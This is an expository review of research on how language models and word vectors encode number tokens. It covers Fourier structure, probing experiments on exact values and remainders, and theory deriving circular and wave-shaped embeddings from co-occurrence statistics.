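Nearest neighbours reveal only the strongest influences on position. A weaker pattern, such as a small shift shared by all even numbers, could be present without changing which tokens are closest. The discrete Fourier transform can detect it. It treats the number tokens as a sequence, from 0 upwards, and measures how strongly their vectors vary with each possible period:

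F(T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi n/T)

Here e(n) is the vector for the number n, and the sum runs over the N numbers from 0 to N − 1. The exponential is a test wave that repeats every T numbers. It combines a cosine and a sine, so it can match a pattern that starts at any point in the cycle. The squared length of F(T) is the power at period T. A Fourier spike is a period with much higher power than the periods around it.

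Consider vectors with a single coordinate, which is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. For the numbers 0 to 7 the values are

+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1

A test wave with period 2 has the same values as the coordinate, so each product is +1 and the sum is 8. The cosine with period 4 has the values 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. The coordinate is +1 wherever this cosine isn't 0, so the products equal the cosine's values and add up to 0. The sine with period 4 also gives 0. All the power is at period 2, where it equals 8²/8 = 8. With 1,000 numbers, the power at period 2 would be 1,000, and it would still be 0 everywhere else.

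By contrast, a coordinate that rises steadily from 0 to 999 has most of its power at the longest periods, and the power falls off smoothly towards the shorter ones, with no spikes. A number line and a last-digit pattern can therefore show up separately in the spectrum of a real embedding table.

Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of a constant and waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, which are 10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This explains why a period of 2.5 can appear even though no property of whole numbers recurs every two and a half steps. A wave with period 2.5 completes two cycles every five steps, so its values at whole numbers repeat every five.

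The spikes can also come from something much simpler than a full code for the last digit. A coordinate that is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all other numbers has equally high spikes at all five periods, but it has the same value for 34 and 37.

### Spikes in GPT-2 and elsewhere

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied this method to GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They took the vectors for the integers from 0 to 520, transformed each coordinate separately, and combined the results into one magnitude per period. The periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

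Their plot shows GPT-2-XL after extra training on addition problems, but the spikes seem to come from its earlier training on ordinary text. They found similar spikes in other pre-trained models, and they found none in the embeddings of a GPT-2-XL trained only on addition, starting from random values.

Zhou and colleagues also divided GPT-2's number vectors into ten groups with k-means and plotted them with t-SNE. The numbers grouped by magnitude and by whether they were multiples of ten, rather than forming one group for each last digit. Multiples of ten were also separate from other numbers in ALBERT's map. Some of the power in GPT-2's spikes may therefore come from the difference between multiples of ten and other numbers, as in the example above.

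At first the spikes looked like a sign of learned arithmetic, particularly as Zhou and colleagues found that removing such waves inside the model damaged its addition. A broader survey has made this reading less convincing. Fu and colleagues computed the spectra of number embeddings from three kinds of system, and divided each spectrum by its median to put them on a common scale:

- Transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each token can draw directly on earlier ones: GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3
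- language models with other designs, many of which carry a running summary of the text forward: Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear
- the older word vectors GloVe and FastText

All of them had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

GloVe is the most informative case because it is trained on co-occurrence counts and never has to solve an arithmetic problem. The spikes therefore don't require a Transformer or any ability to calculate. They appear even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text.

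FastText builds its vectors partly from spelling, but it must have learned its spikes at periods of 10, 5 and 2 from the text as well. Its spelling pieces are at least three characters long, counting the marks at the ends of a word. "117" and "217" therefore share the piece "17>", while "117" and "127" share no piece that marks the final 7. Because this sharing depends on the last two digits together, on its own it would produce a pattern that repeats every hundred numbers, with no special emphasis on those three periods.

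### How closely different models agree

Two models can have spikes at the same periods and still arrange their numbers differently. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Each model has one token for each integer from 0 to 999.

Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, because models differ in vector length and the coordinates of one have no counterpart in another. The study therefore used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, which measures how similar every pair of tokens is within each model and then correlates the two models' lists of similarities. Suppose one model gives the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3) similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The second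 model's values are all lower, but they follow nearly the same pattern, so the correlation is 0.999.

As a baseline, Štefánik and colleagues used 1,000 random tokens that all the models share. For every pair of models, the number tokens matched more closely than the random tokens did. The Phi models matched the other models least closely.

Random tokens are a fairly easy baseline to beat because they are a mixture of words and fragments with no common order, whereas numbers form a closed set that appears in similar ways in every large body of English text. Other ordered sets, such as years, might agree just as well across models. The result shows that the models arrange numbers alike, but not whether this is because they all represent quantity or because their training text has similar statistics.

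In the second comparison, which used the Fourier transform, each model's frequencies were ranked by strength after a PCA, and the top k were kept. The score for a pair of models was the number of frequencies on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of four share three entries, five different frequencies appear, and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. At k = 63, every pair scored 1, meaning that all eight models had the same top 63 frequencies.

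This overlap is far beyond chance, since a sequence of 1,000 numbers has 500 distinct frequencies and two random lists of 63 would share only about eight. But 63 was chosen because it was the largest k with perfect agreement, so it is the most favourable cut-off and was not fixed in advance. Some of the overlap may also come from a rough number line in each model. Any vectors in approximate order by value have a lot of power at the longest periods, which would put many of the same frequencies on every list.

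The random tokens are also an awkward comparison here, because a Fourier transform needs an ordered sequence and random words have no natural order. Above a k of about 250, agreement was even higher for the random tokens than for the number tokens. A better control would use the same number tokens in shuffled order, to show how much of the agreement depends on ascending order.

Štefánik and colleagues call the shared structure almost perfectly universal, but they tested only three model families, all trained mainly on English and all splitting numbers in the same way. They also tested no models above 30 billion parameters, which leaves out OLMo 2 32B, an exception in decoding tests.

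### A number line and a last digit in the same vectors

It may seem that number vectors have to choose between value order and a last-digit pattern, since "27" can't have both "28" and "37" as its nearest neighbour. But a vector has many coordinates, and different ones can hold different information. Three are enough for an example:

v(n) = (0.1n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The first coordinate rises by 0.1 from each number to the next. The other two place the numbers on a circle, with one full turn every ten numbers. Plotted with the first coordinate as height, the numbers form a helix on which 37 is directly above 27.

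On this helix, "27" is 0.63 from "28" and 1.0 from "37", so its nearest neighbours are the numbers just below and above it. A linear probe that uses only the circle can still identify the last digit perfectly, because "7", "17" and "27" are at the same point on the circle. If the line rose by only 0.05 per step, "27" would be 0.5 from "37" and 0.62 from "28". The nearest neighbours would then share a last digit, though a probe could recover exactly the same information as before. Neighbour counts therefore depend on which pattern is larger, and can miss the smaller one completely.

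The smaller pattern may also account for little of the total variation. For the numbers 0 to 99 on the first helix, the line accounts for 89% of the variance and the circle for 11%. This matters for studies that measure how much of a model's number space is explained by size. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which examined hidden states, found that the logarithm of a number's value explained 55–63% of the variance in the distances between numbers, compared with 8–15% for its number of digits. The study planned to look for leftover periodic patterns only if simple curves of magnitude had an R² below 0.20. The R² was always above 0.68, so the study never ran that check. Its results show that size dominates the distances, but the last digit could still be readable from the hidden states.

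A small model trained on a task without any text shows why it can be useful to represent a number's size and identity separately. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, gave their model random sequences of numbers from 1 to 1,000 and trained it to output the largest number so far at each position. The model has to find the largest number and then name it. It finds the largest by comparing vectors by their dot products. The simplest solution is for all the vectors to point in one direction p and be longer for larger numbers, so that E(i) = a(i)p, where a(i) increases with i.

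But such vectors make it impossible to name the number. The model scores each possible answer j by the dot product with an output vector U(j):

E(i) · U(j) = a(i) (p · U(j))

The factor a(i) multiplies all the scores equally, so the same answer scores highest for every number i. Other directions are therefore needed to distinguish the numbers. In the trained model, the first principal component accounted for 70% of the variance and rose almost steadily with the number's value, while the remaining directions identified the number. Replacing only those remaining directions with another number's made the model answer with that other number at 92% of the positions tested.

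The best-known description of this kind for language models is in Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and found similar results in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component of GPT-J's vectors was nearly linear in the number's value, and the Fourier transform had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They combined the linear and periodic parts in a formula like the helix above, with one line and four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The directions for these parts were mostly at right angles, so a probe could read one with little interference from the others.

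The choice of 100 as a period rests partly on an assumption. The authors were wary of long periods but included this one because it was strong and because people write numbers in base ten. They took their vectors from the output of GPT-J's first layer instead of the embedding table. The formula captured what the model needs for addition much better there than in the raw embeddings, so the first layer probably helps build the helix.

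The line in GPT-J doesn't continue smoothly past two digits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark extended the analysis to 360, the first principal component jumped sharply at 100. ALBERT's communities also have a border at 100, and in BERT's UMAP map, one- and two-digit numbers form their own group. Since 99 and 100 differ by only one, a jump between them is easier to explain by how people write numbers and where they use them than by quantity alone.

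## Decoding tests: what can be read off a number's vector

Neighbour counts and Fourier spikes describe how number tokens lie relative to one another. Decoding measures how much information a single vector contains about its own number, such as whether the vector for "427" is enough to identify it as 427. Researchers train a probe, a small and simple model, to predict some property of a number from its vector, and count how often the predictions are right.

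### Why the test needs unseen numbers

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. Training picks the weights that best fit the known examples, but a good fit to those examples may not show that the vectors encode the numbers' values. The largest Llama 3 model has 1,000 number tokens and vectors with 16,384 entries, so a probe has about 16 weights per number token. It could fit the values from 0 to 999 perfectly, just as it could fit 1,000 telephone numbers assigned to the same tokens at random.

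The test therefore has to use numbers that were not in the probe's training data. In the usual method, cross-validation, researchers split the numbers into equal groups called folds. They train a probe on all the folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat this until they have tested on every fold.

It is easy to test a probe on held-out numbers when many numbers share the property it decodes. A hundred of the numbers from 0 to 999 end in 7, so a last-digit probe can train on the other 99 and be tested on 427. Exact value is harder to test because each model has only one vector for 427. An ordinary classifier can't learn the answer "427" without training on that vector, which leaves nothing to test it on. A probe for exact values therefore needs to learn a rule from other numbers that also works for 427.

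Researchers also need to rule out flaws in the setup that would let a probe succeed on any data. As controls, they can replace the vectors with random ones or shuffle the real vectors among the numbers, so that "427" might get the vector for "58". If the probe still does well, its success can't come from a relation between vectors and values.

### Close to the value, but rarely exact

Decoding tests predate today's large language models. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues probed word vectors such as GloVe and found that they captured the size of numbers up to 1,000 quite accurately. Later researchers used linear probes to estimate the logarithm of a number from a language model's hidden states. According to Kadlčík and colleagues, those estimates correlated with the true values but were seldom exactly right, which made the models' number representations look imprecise.

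A probe can have an impressive correlation and still almost never name the right number. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, report that linear models reconstructed numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. The numbers from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of 289, so an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of

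289 × √0.05 ≈ 65

If the errors follow a bell curve, only about 0.6% of the predictions would round to the right number. R² would have to be about 0.999999 for 90% of them to round correctly.

Davies and colleagues also found that the fit got worse with more decimal places and with a mixture of positive and negative numbers. They conclude that language models have fundamental limits in how they encode numbers. But a linear probe can fit poorly either because the vectors are imprecise or because they hold precise information in a form the probe can't read.

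### Four probes for the same vectors

Kadlčík and colleagues argued that the earlier probes were at fault. They worked with the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, all of which have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. They compared four probes:

- linear: a · x + c
- logarithmic: exp(a · x + c) − 1
- binary: (W_out b(n)) · (W_in x)
- sinusoidal: (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x)

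Here x is the number's vector, and a, c, W_in and W_out are learned during training. The linear and logarithmic probes output a value, which is then rounded to the nearest whole number. The logarithmic probe suits vectors in which equal distances represent equal ratios between numbers, but it magnifies errors for large numbers. If its exponent is off by 0.01, a prediction near 9 shifts by about 0.1 and a prediction near 499 shifts by about 5.

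The binary and sinusoidal probes score every n from 0 to 999 and predict the one with the highest score. The binary probe represents n as b(n), the number written in binary, so b(42) is 101010 with some leading zeros. The sinusoidal probe represents n as s(n), a list of the values of many sine and cosine waves at n. In each probe, the matrix W_in reduces the vector x to 100 entries, W_out maps b(n) or s(n) to 100 entries, and the score is the dot product of the two 100-entry vectors.

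This design allows the sinusoidal probe to identify a number that was not in its training data. Suppose that a model's vectors place every number on three circles, which make a full turn every 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers. The probe learns from numbers other than 427 which directions in the vectors correspond to each circle. When it is then given the vector for 427, the 10-number circle gives the last digit, 7. The 100-number circle only has to show that the last two digits are closer to 27 than to 17 or 37, and the 1,000-number circle only has to show that the number is closer to 427 than to 327 or 527. The probe can match this combination to s(427), because s(427) comes from a formula and needs no training example.

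The circles also tolerate much larger errors than a line does. Each position in this example can be off by almost 18 degrees, a twentieth of a turn, without changing the answer. A linear probe has to place 427 within half a unit on a line about 1,000 units long, which requires 100 times the precision.

The experiment used 20 folds, each holding out 50 numbers for testing. Each probe learned to distinguish only the training numbers, but in the test it chose among all 1,000, so random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries.

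The sinusoidal probe did best throughout, recovering the exact value almost every time in nearly all the models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it got 996 of the 1,000 numbers right, misreading only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, 0 and 999 are at the ends of the range, where a number has neighbours on only one side. The probes' accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

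Kadlčík and colleagues see this result as contradicting the earlier conclusion that language models encode numbers linearly. The two findings can be reconciled if number vectors combine a rough line with several circles, as in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. A linear probe would then find the line and get the number's approximate size, while the sinusoidal probe could also use the circles to read the number more precisely.

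The probe's success shows that the vectors follow some regular pattern that carries over to unseen numbers, but not that the pattern consists of clean sine waves. In a later paper, Štefánik and colleagues, including all five people who wrote the four-probe study, point out that this probe doesn't require the vectors to be strictly sinusoidal. W_out can mix the waves in any proportion, and a mixture of many waves can have almost any shape. Real waves are still likely, given the separate evidence from Fourier spikes.

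### Misread numbers and wrong answers

If models rely on these patterns to calculate, they should make more mistakes with numbers whose vectors don't fit them. Kadlčík and colleagues had six of the models add and subtract, and measured the share of wrong answers that involved a number the sinusoidal probe had decoded incorrectly. The share ranged from 0% for subtraction in Llama 3 8B to 41% for addition in OLMo 2 13B. They take this as a sign that the quality of the vectors affects arithmetic, and note that the share tended to be higher where the probe was less accurate.

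But chance alone would produce that tendency, because the more numbers a probe misreads, the more sums will contain one, whether or not the model gets the sum wrong. If a probe misread 22% of the numbers, 39% of all pairs would include at least one misread number, which is the share found among OLMo 2 1B's wrong additions.

For the smallest Llama 3 model, we can calculate how often the four misread numbers would appear in wrong answers by chance. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so "4" was the only misread number that could occur. It is in 0.4% of the possible pairs but was in 4.6% of the wrong additions, more than 11 times the expected share. The subtractions used numbers from 1 to 999, and 0.6% of those pairs include 4, 977 or 999, but only 0.39% of the wrong subtractions did. Misread numbers are therefore linked to errors in addition but not in subtraction, and the link in addition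 depends on a single token, which may be difficult for some other reason. The paper also reports a more direct test, which adjusts the four vectors to fit the pattern.

### An exception: OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe performed poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B. A PCA of its number vectors shows little of the regular wave pattern found in the others, and its Fourier transform has more power spread over the weaker frequencies. If precise arithmetic required sinusoidal input embeddings, this model should be bad at it. Kadlčík and colleagues measured these error rates for the OLMo 2 family:

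| Model | Wrong additions | Wrong subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% |

OLMo 2 32B gets one addition in 2,000 wrong, the lowest error rate in its family. It subtracts about as accurately as the 7-billion-parameter version.

Size alone doesn't explain why its vectors are irregular, because Llama 3 70B is more than twice as large and has vectors with clear waves. The model may store numbers in a form that none of the four probes captures well. It may also build a regular representation after the embedding table, as GPT-J seems to do in its first layer. Either way, a probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on the information in a vector, and a model can calculate well without this structure in its input embeddings.

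The exception also limits the later claim by Štefánik and colleagues that sinusoidal number representations are almost perfectly universal. They excluded OLMo 2 32B because of its size, so the close agreement they found among smaller models doesn't show that the exception was a mistake.

### Reading remainders

Remainders are easier to test than exact values, because many numbers share each one. But accuracy is hard to compare between them. Guessing whether a number is even is right half the time, while guessing its last digit is right a tenth of the time. Fu and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0% means chance and 100% means perfect. For T equally common classes,

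κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

If a probe gets 86.9% of last digits right, κ is (0.869 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 85.4%. The same accuracy at telling even from odd numbers gives a κ of only 73.8%, because guessing gets half of them right. A negative κ means the probe does worse than guessing.

Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read remainders from the input embeddings of eight pretrained models. The smallest was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the largest was DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. For each model they used all the numbers from 0 to 999 with a token of their own, between 819 and 1,000 of them, and averaged the results of ten-fold cross-validation over three random seeds. The table gives κ in per cent for division by each number:

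| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
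| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

The probes mostly do better when fewer decimal digits determine the remainder. A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10, and the probes read these remainders almost perfectly in every model. The last two digits determine the remainder on division by 4, which is somewhat harder to read. Remainders on division by 3, 7, 8 and 9 depend on all three digits, and the results are much weaker in most models. This may also be why the binary probe did worse than the sinusoidal one. Binary digits repeat with periods of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and only the first two periods match patterns that are easy to read from the vectors.

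Remainders on division by 3 are harder to explain by notation, because a number's remainder can't be inferred from its last digit. Yet Mamba 2.8B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 all score close to 100%. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can't beat chance unless the vectors contain a pattern with the matching period, so these models must have learned one. Fu and colleagues also suggest that such remainders become readable in larger or newer models, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Falcon-Mamba 7B scores only 48.5% and the much smaller Mamba 2.8B scores 99.4%.

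DeepSeek-V3 is the only one of the eight models where a probe can easily read a number's remainder on division by 7 or 9 from its vector, with κ of 84.4% for 7 and 92.0% for 9. For 7, the probe is right about 87% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3 is also by far the largest of the models, but one example isn't enough to tell whether its size, its training data or something else made the difference.

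Several of the low scores for 7 and 9 are clearly below chance, although Fu and colleagues describe them as chance level. In GPT-2 XL, a κ of −12.8% means that the probe found the right remainder on division by 7 for only about 3% of the numbers. A likely reason is that numbers close in value have similar vectors. The vectors most similar to that of "42" probably include those of "41" and "43", but no other number within six steps of 42 has the same remainder on division by 7. A probe that relies on similar vectors will therefore tend to give wrong answers.

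The vectors may still contain the information that these probes failed to find. The sinusoidal probe recovers almost every value in the smallest Llama 3 model, and anyone who knows that a number is 427 can work out that dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 0. But a linear probe can't carry out that extra calculation. Whether a property counts as being "in" a vector therefore depends partly on how much calculation the probe is allowed to do.

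### Readable information and its use

Success on unseen numbers shows that the vectors share a pattern that depends on value. If the model gave each number an arbitrary vector and memorised what to do with it, training on other numbers would not help decode 427, as the results with shuffled embeddings confirm.

The pattern could still come from text statistics, because a probe tests only whether an arrangement is regular, not how it arose. In simple word-vector models, co-occurrence alone arranges the months in a circle, and a probe could read each month's position in the year off that circle. A language model might acquire decodable number vectors in the same way, without learning to count or add.

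Decoding also does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* gives an example from hidden states, not input embeddings.

The 2026 paper tested whether models can tell which of two numbers is larger when they are written in different notations. Asked directly, seven open models were right between 50% and 70% of the time (chance is 50%). Linear probes trained on the same models' hidden states were right between 93% and 99% of the time. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the task, while the models saw only one worked example. Even so, Mistral 7B did no better than chance, while a linear probe on its hidden states was right 96% of the time.

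## Theory: how text statistics alone can shape number vectors

The origin of patterns in number vectors is easiest to study in word-vector models such as GloVe, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. In simplified versions of these models, one can calculate the vectors directly from the co-occurrence counts.

### From counts to vectors

Raw co-occurrence counts mostly reflect how common the words are. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

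PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i) is the share of the text made up of word i, and P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs made up of i and j. Suppose "42" makes up 0.1% of a text and "years" 0.2%. If they were unrelated, they would form 0.0002% of the pairs. If they instead form 0.001%, they occur together five times as often as expected, and their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Unrelated words have a PMI of 0, and words that occur together less often than expected have a negative PMI.

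The word-vector program word2vec never calculates PMI, but Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that it learns PMI indirectly. The program gives each word one vector for its role as a word and another for its role as context. For every real pair in the text it also draws k random pairs, and it learns to tell the two kinds apart by the dot product of the vectors. If a pair turns up R times as a real pair and S times as a random one, the best guess that it is real is R/(R + S). The model turns a dot product x into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which equals R/(R + S) when e^x = R/S. Since S is k times the number expected for unrelated words, the best dot product is

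w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Multiplying the two sets of vectors together therefore reproduces the table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. Splitting a table into such a product is called factorization, and it is exact only if the vectors are long enough. Shorter vectors keep the strongest patterns and lose the rest. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) shows that GloVe essentially factorizes a PMI table as well.

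It seems to follow that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, but Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof of this for word2vec. The step is easy to prove in the simplified model that Karkada and colleagues use. That model has one vector per word and replaces PMI with a close approximation that stays between −2 and 2:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

The vectors come from the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector φ is a list with one value per word that the table only rescales, by a factor λ:

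Σ M(i, j) φ(j) = λ φ(i)

The sum runs over all words j. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of |λ|, supplies one coordinate of every word's vector. Dividing both sides by λ shows that the coordinate φ(i) depends on word i only through row i of the table, which lists the word's associations with all other words. If "42" and "43" have identical rows, their vectors are identical, and if their rows differ slightly, their main coordinates differ slightly too. This holds even if the two tokens never appear in the same sentence.

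### Why interchangeable tokens form a category

Digits can often replace one another without making a sentence ungrammatical or even odd. Most numbers can follow "page" or a currency sign and come before "kilometres" or "people". Their rows in the PMI table therefore share a large component that the rows for words such as "blue" lack.

We can write a number's vector as v(n) = c + u(n), where c is shared by all numbers and u(n) is specific to n. Suppose c has a squared length of 0.3, each u(n) has a squared length of 0.7, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. Every pair of number tokens then has a cosine similarity of 0.3, which is far above chance, even though the vectors are not ordered by value. The shared part makes number tokens cluster together, but any ordering by value has to come from the specific parts. PCA on the number tokens alone subtracts their average, which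 removes c, so the resulting map shows only how the numbers are arranged relative to one another.

This account is also consistent with the borders on the vocabulary maps, such as those between "5" and "five" or "42" and "42%", because these tokens appear in different places in a sentence.

### The probability signature

Language models predict the next token instead of factorizing a table, but a related argument applies to them. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, calculated how training moves each vector. To a first approximation, the input vector E(s) of a token s changes at the rate

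dE(s)/dt ≈ r(s) Σ P(t | s) U(t)

Here r(s) is how often s occurs, P(t | s) is the share of those occurrences followed by token t, and U(t) is the output vector of t. The sum runs over the vocabulary. Training therefore pushes the input vector of "42" towards a weighted average of the output vectors of the tokens that follow it. It also pushes each token's output vector towards the input vectors of the tokens that come before it.

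Yao and Xu call such distributions probability signatures. Their formula leaves out the model's own predictions, and the theory doesn't yet cover attention, which a Transformer uses to take in information from earlier tokens.

They first tested the idea on small networks trained to add. Each input consisted of one number from 101 to 140 and two numbers from 11 to 20, which they called anchors. Training gave the networks no information about these tokens except which answers went with them. Sums that include 11 run from 123 to 171, those with 12 from 124 to 172, and those with 20 from 132 to 180. The answers for 11 therefore overlap more with those for 12 than with those for 20, and the anchors' input vectors were indeed in numerical order after training.

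In another version of the task, the answers wrapped around after 40 values, so every anchor had the same distribution of answers and appeared with the same numbers. A linear model then gave all ten anchors vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, with no order. This is good evidence that the overlap produced the order in the first version. But a network with a nonlinear layer still learned the order, though more slowly, by using a three-way statistic, namely which numbers appear with a given anchor when the answer is fixed. A theory based only on pairs of tokens would not account for this way of learning the order.

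Yao and Xu then trained small models with the architecture of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on five parts of the Pile, a public collection of text. Tokens with similar next-token distributions tended to have similar input vectors, and the match was best for the most similar vectors. In the part containing mathematics problems, "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" often serve as denominators, usually followed by "*" or ")". Their vectors were very similar to one another but not to the vector of "/e", which never occurs in that text. Since "/e" is spelled like the others, this case separates the effect of usage from that of spelling.

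Yao and Xu compared Qwen2.5-3B's vectors for the digits 0 to 9 with the distributions of preceding and following tokens in the five text samples. In both, the digits fell in numerical order. The comparison covers only ten tokens, and the samples aren't the model's training data. Yao and Xu warn that the method may not work for every open model.

One possible source of this order is the sequence in which people write numbers. *Spatial structure in the cultural ecosystem of number* reports that smaller numbers tend to come first in phrases, as in "19 dogs and 32 cats". The tokens after a small number would then differ systematically from those after a large one. Word-vector models that treat left and right neighbours the same lose this information, but a model that predicts the next token can use it.

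### Distance alone can produce waves

Similar contexts explain why numbers might cluster and why neighbouring values might be close together. Karkada and colleagues go further by proving that the months as a whole form a circle. Their proof assumes that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are, so January and February are as strongly associated as November and December.

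A small example with the four seasons shows what follows. Let each season have an association of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons on either side, and 0 with the opposite season:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. A cosine wave with one cycle per year has the values (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying each row by this wave and adding up gives (2, 0, −2, 0), which is twice the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector with λ = 2. The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with λ = 2. The constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) has λ = 4, but it doesn't distinguish the seasons, and PCA removes it. The fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), has λ = 0, so it contributes nothing.

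After scaling, the cosine and sine supply these coordinates:

- spring: (1, 0)
- summer: (0, 1)
- autumn: (−1, 0)
- winter: (0, −1)

The seasons lie on a circle in the right order. Adding 1 to each dot product, to account for the constant list, gives back the original table exactly. The calculation uses no information about circles or the meaning of the words.

The same thing happens with any number of items in a cycle. Shifting a wave by one place gives a mixture of the sine and cosine with the same period, so a table whose rows are shifted copies of each other can't change a wave's period. The variance each wave contributes depends on the Fourier transform of the associations. Karkada and colleagues found that the associations between months fall off roughly exponentially with the time between them, which gives the slowest waves the most variance. When the fall-off is gradual, the wave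 with two cycles per year has about a quarter of the variance of the wave with one. The first two principal components therefore show a circle, and the third bends it into a saddle.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test for the twelve months of the year, using 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The average association at each distance between months accounted for 87% of the variation in association among individual pairs. On the main circle, the median angle between consecutive months was 31 degrees; evenly spaced months would be 30 degrees apart.

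Years don't form a cycle, so the waves have to fit between two ends. The slowest wave runs roughly from −1 at the oldest year through 0 in the middle to 1 at the newest. The next is low at both ends and high in the middle. These two waves form an arch when plotted against each other, like the horseshoe that Wennberg and Henter found for the numbers from 0 to 100 in ALBERT. Faster waves add ripples along the curve. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes for the years from 1700 to 2020 in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, with kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. They also found similar curves in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B.

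The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a year, since a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Each faster wave makes the approximation more accurate. For items in one dimension, Karkada and colleagues proved that the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as one over the number of components it uses.

The theory fits real data only approximately. Its simplest form assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half were negative in the Wikipedia data. The theory predicted the waves' periods and relative sizes more accurately than their absolute sizes.

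### Removing the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle in the correct order after the associations between them are erased, so the circle does not come only from those associations. They describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the table of associations, giving every pair of months the value for unrelated words. From the edited table, which covered 25,000 words, they calculated vectors with 1,000 entries. They left out "May" because of its other meanings. The dot products between the month vectors came close to the erased associations.

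The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so each month keeps a distinctive row even without the other months. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many words at once. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a season t_i in which it is most common:

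P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

The function g is highest at 0 and falls off on either side. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. Association by distance, which was an assumption before, now follows from the model.

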